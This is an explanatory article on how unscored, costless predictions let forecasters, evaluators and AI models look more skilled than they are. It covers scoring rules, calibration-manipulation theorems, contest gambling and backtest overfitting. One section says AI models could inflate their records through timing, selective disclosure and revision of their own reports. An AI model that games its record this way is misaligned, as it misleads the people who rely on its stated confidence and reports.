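# How unscored and costless predictions let AI forecasters, evaluators and models game their track records

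## What is a costless prediction, and how is a forecast scored?

A costless prediction is a claim about the future whose maker loses no money, rank, reputation or reward if it turns out wrong. A prediction is unscored if no rule was set in advance for scoring it against the outcome. Many public statements about artificial intelligence are both costless and unscored. People still use them to judge someone's track record, which is that person's past predictions and how they turned out, and they trust the next prediction more if the record looks good. Gaming a track record means making it look better than the skill behind it, whether or not anyone intends to.

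### A prediction about office work

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks "within the next 12 to 18 months". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, according to The Decoder's news report on the interview, *Microsoft AI CEO*. His prediction is fairly specific for a statement of this kind, because it gives a window of roughly February to August 2027. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) set it beside looser remarks by other executives, including Elon Musk's view that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2026. A claim that something "could" arrive by a date is not proved wrong if it doesn't arrive.

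Suleyman's prediction would be hard to score in August 2027. It gives no probability, so a speaker who was 55% sure and one who was 99% sure would have used the same words. "Most" might mean most tasks on a list or most hours in a week. "Fully automated" might mean that software can do the work, or that firms have stopped paying people to do it. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the prediction came true, and Suleyman faces no definite penalty if it didn't.

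Reports of the prediction even differ on when its window ends. On 16 May, an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still gave the window as 12 to 18 months (OECD, *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs*, 2026). Six days later, a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) subtracted the time already elapsed and found 9 to 15 months left. A reader who counted from the OECD entry would wait until November 2027 before calling the prediction wrong.

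People later disagreed about what the prediction meant. In June, an interviewer for The Verge's podcast Decoder asked Suleyman whether he stood by the timeline. He replied, in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, that he had said "tasks", which are components of a job, and that people had confused the two. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* and *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) both treated this as a retraction. Suleyman has a point, since the February quotation does contain the word "tasks". But the interviewer also reasonably argued that being a lawyer will look very different if software fully automates most of what a lawyer does. They may both have been arguing in good faith, but they disagreed about the content of a prediction four months after Suleyman made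 it and eight months before its window opened, and no document could settle the question.

Resolution is the decision, under stated criteria, on how a forecasting question came out. A version of the claim that could resolve might be "There is a 70% probability that, by 31 August 2027, at least five of nine named accountants will judge that some AI system on public sale completes more than half the tasks on a published list for their profession without human correction." If the speaker also bets $10,000 on it, the prediction has a stake, which is whatever its maker would lose if it is wrong.

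### Scored or not, costly or not

Scoring and cost are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. Suleyman's remark is unscored and close to costless. (A hostile interview is a cost of a sort, but this one came before anyone could know the outcome, so it was a price for boldness and not for error.)

A prediction can be scored and still be costless, meaning that its maker loses nothing if it is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores language models' forecasts of real events. A poor score there has no consequences for the model, although it may hurt the company that built it. A prediction is both scored and costly when its score is used to train the model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports experiments in which the training reward was the model's score on questions drawn from past news events.

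Some predictions carry a stake but are never scored, and they are easy to overlook because they rarely look like forecasts. A firm that dismisses half its accountants because it expects software to replace them has made a prediction, and it will lose money if it is wrong. But it probably never wrote down a probability, and no outsider can add the case to anyone's record. The stake gives the firm a reason to think hard, but others can learn little from its prediction. When forecasts are scored but carry no stake, others can read the record, although the forecasters may not have thought hard about them.

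### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call costless, uncheckable statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows a fact, and a receiver who doesn't know it has to act. If both want the same thing, the sender can tell the truth and the receiver can believe it, but talk is useless if their interests are exactly opposed. The paper analyzes the case in between, where the sender wants the receiver to act on a number somewhat higher than the true one.

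*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives a version that can be worked out by hand. Let the truth be a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of office tasks that AI will handle in two years, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to $\theta$. The speaker, who perhaps sells AI, wants the action to equal $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the speaker's bias. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the action taken and the one they wanted.

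Take $b = 0.1$. Exact honesty cannot last, because a listener who took every number at face value would give the speaker a reason to add 0.1. If the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add 0.2, and so on. What can last is a coarse message, "low" or "high", with the boundary at the point where the speaker does not care which of the two the listener hears. Successive boundaries $c_n$ then obey

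$$c_{n+1} = 2c_n - c_{n-1} + 4b.$$

With two messages the outer boundaries are 0 and 1, so $1 = 2c_1 + 0.4$ and the boundary between the messages, $c_1$, is 0.3. A listener who hears "low" acts on 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" acts on 0.65. A speaker who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 from either action, so the speaker gains nothing by switching messages. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, because three would require a first boundary below zero. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

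"Low" is a more precise message than "high". It places the truth in the bottom 30% of the range, while "high", the message the speaker is biased toward, covers the other 70%. If the analogy holds, a company that profits from excitement about AI gives its audience more information when it plays its products down than when it talks them up.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. The model's assumptions are a bigger problem for the analogy. The listener in the model knows exactly how biased the speaker is and corrects for it, so nobody is fooled on average, whereas newspaper readers may not know the bias or may not correct for it. The model also assumes that the speaker feels no discomfort at lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure,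 where people can withhold facts but cannot state false ones, as the other. Verifiable disclosure is probably the better model of a laboratory that publishes genuine test results but chooses which ones to publish.

Forecasts also have an advantage over the model's messages, because anyone who kept a forecast can eventually compare it with what happened.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the most common way of comparing probability forecasts with outcomes. He complained that forecasters were "playing the system". They often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather, so they forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

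For a question with a yes or no answer, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gives 100% to the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Published scores don't all use this scale. Brier added the errors on "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every number, and some papers reverse the scale. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), on training models to reason, subtracts the error from 1 so that higher is better.

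The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not, where $p$ is the forecast probability of the event. It differs most from the Brier score at the extremes, where a forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty.

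Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability $q$ and states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the added penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when $p = q$. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes that the expected logarithmic penalty splits similarly into an unavoidable part and a part that measures the gap between the two probabilities.

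A forecaster who is 70% sure of an outcome has an expected Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ if they state 70%. Stating 100% adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$, for a total of 0.30.

| Stated probability (belief: 70%) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do best to exaggerate. Capping a proper score can also make it fail. The logarithmic score's infinite penalties are awkward in practice, so programmers sometimes cap them. *AlphaBet* (2026), from a project that trains language models to forecast events, proves that the logarithmic score is no longer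 proper if it treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Someone who is 99.95% sure does better to say 100%, since the cap makes the penalty for being wrong the same either way. The incentive to exaggerate is tiny, but it affects near-certain claims, where overconfidence does the most damage.

A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. On a single question, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% outscores one who reports 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten if that belief is accurate. The exaggerator falls behind only as questions accumulate, so a short record can easily make the exaggerator look like the better forecaster. The choice of proper rule can also affect what a forecaster learns from being scored. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five proper rules as training rewards. The model trained on the Brier score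 ended with the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

### Calibration, and other ways of building a record

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given probability $p$ happen about a fraction $p$ of the time. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained in only half the cases where forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, so they were badly overconfident at that end of the scale. Good calibration alone is little evidence of skill, since a forecaster can have it while knowing nothing about the individual days.

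For that reason, people often compare a forecaster's score with the score from forecasting the base rate every time. In a smaller example of Brier's, with ten forecasts and three wet days, the forecasters scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42. The usual skill score is one minus the forecasters' score divided by the base-rate score, here about 0.55, where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect.

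There are quicker ways to build a record than waiting for outcomes. A backtest tries out a forecasting method or trading strategy on events whose outcomes are already known. In paper trading, a trader records trades at market prices and gets a score without risking any money. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so one can read the price as a probability. These markets use either real or play money.

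### Who makes the claims, and how records improve without skill

Much of what the public and governments hear about where AI is going comes from forecasters, evaluators and AI models themselves. Forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. Evaluators test systems for danger, often with help from red-teamers, whom a company pays or invites to find harmful behaviour. When evaluators find that a model is safe to release, they are in effect predicting what will happen after release. AI models report on their own answers and work. If a model gives its answer a 95% chance of being correct, someone could score that forecast against the correct answer. Someone could also check a model's report that it has finished a task.

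Forecasters, evaluators and models can all improve a record without improving any forecast, in three ways. The first is timing, or choosing when to make a prediction. A forecaster who waits until an election is nearly over will look accurate. The second is selective disclosure, which means showing an unrepresentative selection of attempts or forecasts and withholding the rest. The third is revision, which means changing a prediction after first stating it, whether by replacing the old probability with a new one or by giving a new account of what the words meant. Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs works as a revision for anyone who understood his February claim to be about jobs, even if he only ever meant tasks.

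A proper scoring rule does not remove any of these levers, because its guarantee covers only the number a forecaster states once the question and the time are fixed. People can also use the levers without being dishonest. A careful person uses timing when they wait for good evidence before making a forecast. A research team writes up the one test that found something and leaves out the four that found nothing, because null results make a dull paper. Selection can also come from people who made no prediction themselves, as when journalists call back the analyst whose last prediction came true.

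## Can a forecaster who knows nothing earn a good record?

Yes. A forecaster who knows nothing can be one of the few in a large crowd who happen to guess right, can pass many statistical tests by randomising forecasts, and can win a contest by basing every answer on the same guess.

### Lucky survivors and the tipster's fraud

Suppose 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and each guess has an even chance of being right. About half of them get the first question right, about a quarter get the first two right, and so on. The expected number with all ten right is

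$$1024 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 1,$$

and another ten people should get exactly nine. Whoever gets ten out of ten still has only a 50% chance on the eleventh question.

Adding some skilled people to the crowd helps less than one might expect. Suppose ten of the 1,024 really know something and answer each question correctly with probability 70%. Each of them has a 2.8% chance of a perfect record, so the expected number of perfect records is 0.28 among the skilled and 0.99 among the guessers. A perfect record is about three and a half times as likely to come from a guesser. To work this out, a listener needs the trial count, which is the number of attempts people made, including those that nobody shows. Journalists who call back last year's successful analyst rarely have it. (The same arithmetic applies to a team that tries many trading strategies or AI models and reports the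 best one.)

A fraudster can deliberately produce a perfect record without any forecasting skill. Mathematical Investor's *The rise of quantitative investing* describes one version, in which an adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a security will go up and the other half that it will go down. A month later, the adviser writes only to the 5,120 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds and 20,460 letters, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row. This happens whatever the market does, and each of the ten can check that every prediction they received was genuine.

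The scheme could take less than ten months. *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that a scammer could put several predictions in one email, with a different combination for each group of recipients.

The full scheme may be more common in fiction than in real life. A commenter in the forum thread *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?* (2012) traced it to a 1957 episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*, and Pun and colleagues remarked on its absence from email. But a one-round version certainly existed. Sports Illustrated's *1 900 ripoffs* (1991) described a telephone tipster who urged one group of callers to back Pitt to beat Notre Dame in a "blowout" and another group to back the reverse. The trade called this "double-siding", and it guaranteed that some customers would be satisfied and call again.

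### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Whether a long record exposes a guesser depends on how people test the record. A natural test is whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does, as long as the forecaster may randomise. The result dates from 1991, but several journal editors rejected it without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

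The randomising is essential. If the forecaster's rule is fixed, an opponent who knows it and controls the weather, the "rainmaker", can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with showing that no fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. A rainmaker who doesn't know which forecast the dice will pick cannot do this.

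Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof of the theorem. Treat forecasting as a game that lasts $T$ days. Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain, and the forecaster chooses one of $N$ evenly spaced probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% when $N = 10$. Both remember all earlier days, but neither sees the other's choice for today. At the end, the forecaster's penalty is the calibration error

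$$K = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(d) - d\bigr|,$$

where $n(d)$ is the number of days with forecast $d$ and $\bar a(d)$ is the fraction of those days on which it rained.

Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan, which may itself involve dice. The forecaster can then announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the error. Chance adds a little more, because the fraction of rainy days will not exactly match the probability, but this part shrinks as the days accumulate. Hart shows that the expected total satisfies

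$$E[K] \le \frac{1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}},$$

which is $1/N$ when $T = N^3$.

So for every plan the rainmaker might have, some reply keeps the expected error to $1/N$. The forecaster doesn't need to know the plan, because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem covers games in which both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise among them. If every plan of one player has a good enough reply in such a game, the other player has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all the plans. In general, having a reply to each plan doesn't mean that one reply works for all of them. Hart's example is that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Here the theorem guarantees the forecaster a randomised strategy that keeps the expected error to $1/N$ whatever the weather. Keeping the expected error to 10 percentage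 points takes 1,000 daily forecasts, and keeping it to 5 points takes 8,000, or about 22 years.

Hart's proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Other proofs do, and *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a method called forecast hedging as extremely simple. It uses the forecaster's past errors and no information about today's weather. Suppose that on the days when the forecaster said 45%, it has rained on two more days than the forecasts implied, and on the days when the forecaster said 55%, it has rained on two fewer. Today the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45% and 55%. If it rains, a forecast of 45% makes the first discrepancy worse by 0.55 of a day, while a forecast of 55% improves the second by 0.45. If it stays dry, 45% improves the first by 0.45 and 55% worsens the second by 0.55. Whether or not it rains, the total discrepancy grows by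 only 0.05 of a day on average, which corresponds to a calibration error of about 5 percentage points.

### Would a harder test help?

A tester could check more than calibration. But *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result to any countable list of calibration-type tests, such as all those that a computer could run, and an ignorant forecaster can pass every test on the list at once. (In that case no computer could carry out the forecasting scheme, so this is a result about what is possible in principle.)

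More general theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass almost any test that is fair to real experts, meaning that someone who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. The theorems differ in what else they assume, and *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) sets out the differences. Sandroni's 2003 theorem applies to tests that are fair in this sense within a fixed number of observations and that use only the forecasts actually made. Shmaya's 2008 theorem keeps the restriction to forecasts actually made but drops the fixed number of observations. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) makes a similar assumption, that a decision to reject a forecaster cannot depend on what the forecaster would have said after events that have not happened yet.

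A tester can escape these theorems by requiring a complete theory at the start instead of one probability a day. The theory must give a probability for tomorrow after every possible history, including those that never occur. There are tests of such theories that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass forever. In practice they may not help much, because Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can still delay rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance, which could be the length of a career. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. For each possible truth, the true theory would probably survive the test, so the theorem implies that there is a way of picking a theory at random that will probably survive whatever the truth is.

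These arguments depend mostly on the tester being fair, meaning that the tester rules out no theory in advance. A tester who is willing to rule out some theories can sometimes do better. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which excluding every theory close to a particular one lets the tester catch an ignorant forecaster within a bounded time. However, an expert whose theory is true also fails if that theory is among those excluded.

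These theorems show what someone could do who knew the test, was free to randomise and had a long enough run of questions. They are not evidence about real forecasters, and few pundits make 1,000 forecasts.

### Calibrated forecasts can still score badly

The theorems also don't show that an ignorant forecaster can get a good Brier score. Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather that alternates, with rain on every odd day and none on even days. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error, this time using squared gaps, and a term they call refinement, which is the variance of the weather among days that received the same forecast. Refinement is low when the forecaster has grouped similar days together.

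| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on odd days, 0% on even days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on odd days, 25% on even days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the pattern. A forecaster who alternates between 75% and 25% would fail a calibration test, yet has a Brier score four times better. Forecasters with no knowledge can push their calibration error toward zero by randomising, but they cannot do the same for refinement, which reflects expertise. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

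*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where calibration favours the less useful forecaster. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and forecasters give a probability for each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

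A low Brier score doesn't prove skill either, because some questions are easy. With so many long shots, even the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% scored very well. To judge skill, we need to compare the score with another on the same questions, ideally from someone who knows something about them.

But the comparison is fair only if the forecasters cannot see each other's answers before giving their own. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can watch an expert and replace each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the expert said the same thing. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the expert said 70%, the copier says 40%. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" and prove that in the long run it beats the expert's Brier score by the expert's whole calibration error, which would be $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on those days. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster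 and Hart (2026) found that a forecaster who is well calibrated under the Brier score is also well calibrated under every bounded proper rule, but one who calibeats a rival under the Brier score may fail to do so under another rule.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

Comparing forecasters can also fix the calibration test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, Ann says there is a 40% chance of rain on each of 400 days. Bea says 30% on 200 of those days, and it rains on 60 of them. She says 50% on the other 200, and it rains on 100. It rained on 40% of all the days, so Ann is perfectly calibrated when judged alone. But she fails cross-calibration, because it rained on 30% of the days in one group and 50% in the other. More generally,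 if two forecasters keep disagreeing by more than a rounding margin, they cannot both pass.

Someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If such an expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a small set of possible truths. "Small" is a technical term from topology here and does not mean "improbable". No single upper limit on how long the ignorant forecaster might take to fail holds for every case.

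The test is weaker if every forecaster is ignorant, because one who knows the others' strategies can still find a way to pass. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version stops two ignorant forecasters from passing together, except on a small set of outcomes, but it sometimes fails a true expert. It also requires that forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices. If they could, they would give identical forecasts, and the tester would have nothing to compare.

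Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, used a simpler test. It multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this is the same as picking the better total logarithmic score. If one forecaster says 70% every day, another says 50%, and it rains on 70 days out of 100, the first product is about 3,700 times the second. They proved that when one of two forecasters knows the truth, the test identifies that person to any desired degree of reliability within a fixed time. The test is a natural choice for picking the better of two forecasters, but it can't show whether either is any good, because it also picks a winner when both are charlatans.

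A second forecaster makes so much difference because the comparison can reveal what the first one doesn't know. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether that day's chance of rain is 90% or 10%. Someone who never sees the coin and always says 50% is giving a correct probability, so a fair test of that person alone has to pass them. A tester can tell how much they were missing only if someone who sees the coin forecasts the same days.

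### When learning is costly and so is being wrong

A tester with only one forecaster could try using payments and fines. In a 2011 example by Olszewski and Sandroni, a forecaster receives a payment $u$ up front, names one of $n$ possible outcomes as the one that will not happen, and pays a fine $d$ if it does. An ignorant forecaster can name an outcome at random, which limits the expected fine to $d/n$. An expert who knows that all the outcomes are equally likely can do no better. So an ignorant forecaster would also accept any contract that every expert would accept.

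Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025) reply in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* that real experts rarely start out knowing the truth, but they have some knowledge and can pay to learn more, which a charlatan cannot do. One of their examples has two outcomes, and the chance of the first is either one third or two thirds. The payment is 280 and the fine is 600. A charlatan who guesses at random expects $280 - 300 = -20$ and turns the contract down. An expert who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would also expect to lose 20 without research, but can spend 20 on a study that identifies the right one three times in four. The study lowers the chance of the fine from 1/2 to 5/12, so the expert expects $280 - 250 - 20 = 10$ and accepts.

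This is probably closer to how most experts work than a model in which they know the exact probabilities. But the contract has to fit the costs of learning, and the main theorem assumes that charlatans judge the deal by its worst case. A more optimistic charlatan might sign. The contract also needs the fine, because a charlatan who loses nothing by being wrong will take the 280 and guess.

### Gambling for first place

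Organisers of forecasting contests usually rank entrants by a proper score and reward the top few, and they rarely fine anyone. This is cheaper and attracts more attention than paying everyone according to their score. But a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who want the best expected score, and the forecast most likely to come first often differs from the honest one.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes 90%, and only the one with the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. This worsens their expected Brier score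 by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, but the contest does not penalize them for it.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters typically do best to exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Their forecasts may look overconfident even when their private beliefs are well calibrated, although a reader who understands their incentives can correct for the exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues also cite a later model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. The exaggeration may therefore do little harm to the contest's organiser, but it makes the winner's record a poor guide to their skill.

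Some contest winners have described choosing their forecasts to improve their chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

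The gamble works best when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would work out each answer under a Republican and a Democratic president and average the two, but one who wants to come first should answer every question as if one side had already won.

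In their example, a hidden fair coin decides whether each toss in a long series will land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always says 1/3, and an honest one who hasn't seen the hidden coin says 1/2. The table shows their expected logarithmic penalties per toss, where lower is better.

| Forecast for heads | If tosses favour heads | If tosses favour tails | Average |
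|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins over a long series. One of the two gamblers nearly always wins, though neither knew anything the honest forecaster didn't. It takes 1,024 people guessing to expect one perfect record on ten independent questions, but only two if a single election settles all ten.

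Changing the scoring formula cannot fix this completely. Witkowski and colleagues proved that any contest picking its winner without randomness leaves some forecasters with no strict incentive to be honest. They propose awarding the prize by a weighted lottery instead.

Paleka and colleagues left open whether language models gamble this way, because the models they knew of were too inconsistent to apply one assumption across a whole set of questions. But a benchmark can reward the gamble even if no model or developer intends it. If many models favor different candidates in an election, those that happened to favor the winner will rank highest, and their scores will overstate how well they are likely to do on the next set of questions.

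## What happens when only the best of many attempts is reported?

The best of many attempts usually looks better than it is, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. If 27 attempts are equally good and differ only by chance, the best should score above its true level by about twice the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether it came from one attempt or 27. The formulas for the size of this effect come from research on trading strategies, and they also work for AI models.

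### Backtest overfitting

A computer can backtest thousands or even millions of versions of a trading strategy on the same price history, and some will do well even if none has any merit. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, call the result backtest overfitting. They measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If $\mu$ is the average excess return per period, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $q$ the number of periods in a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is

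$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that beats government notes by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Investors can only estimate a strategy's true Sharpe ratio from a limited history. A strategy with no merit has a true ratio of zero, but an estimate from $y$ years of data has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, so after one year the strategy could easily show a ratio of 1.

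Now suppose a researcher tries $N$ independent strategies, all worthless, and keeps the best. For large $N$, its expected score in standard errors is approximately

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right],$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $e \approx 2.718$, and $Z^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve. For $N = 27$ this is $0.423 \times 1.79 + 0.577 \times 2.21 = 2.03$.

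With more years of data the same luck produces a smaller Sharpe ratio, so the formula also gives a minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best of $N$ worthless strategies down to a Sharpe ratio of $S$, a researcher needs about

$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2 \text{ years.}$$

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best, five years | Years needed to keep it to 1 |
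|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 27 | 2.03 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

A researcher who tries 45 independent strategies on five years of data should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if all of them are worthless. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfit. Setting aside some data for a final test doesn't solve the problem if the researcher can look at that data beforehand or try again after a bad result. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who avoided this by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results over the following six months.

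### Deflating a Sharpe ratio

In one example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the size of loss that would trigger a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which made 8,800 combinations. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, even though the prices contained no pattern.

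Bailey and López de Prado, who co-wrote the paper, later developed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It compares the reported ratio with the ratio expected from the best of $N$ worthless strategies, rather than with zero, and converts the difference into a probability. It also adjusts for the length of the record and for returns that aren't normally distributed.

Many of the 8,800 rules were nearly the same, so suppose they were equivalent to only 50 independent rules. The best of 50 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.14 over four years. The reported 1.27 is about a quarter of a standard error above that, and the probability on this test that the strategy has real merit falls from over 99% to about 60%. Nobody can make this correction without knowing roughly how many strategies the researcher tried and how similar they were.

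### What happened to strategies after their backtests

Two studies followed real strategies beyond their backtests. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a now-closed website where members wrote and backtested trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of later market data that its author could not have used. The backtested Sharpe ratio accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance ($R^2 < 0.025$).

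Noise explains some of this failure. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results. But noise doesn't explain all of it, because a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests reached an $R^2$ of 0.17 on strategies it had not seen. The study also found that the more often an author had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This pattern is better evidence of overfitting than the low $R^2$, because noise alone would not produce it.

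In the discussion on Quantopian's forum, the winner of the site's first contest described searching the web for stocks that had done well during the backtest period and building a strategy from them. This let later information leak into the backtest, which is also a problem in tests of language models. The strategy did very well during the contest's month of new data but failed afterward.

The second study covered 215 strategies that 17 investment banks were selling to investors, according to *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), Alpha Architect's summary of work by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% once it went live. Only 18 of the 215 matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative ratios.

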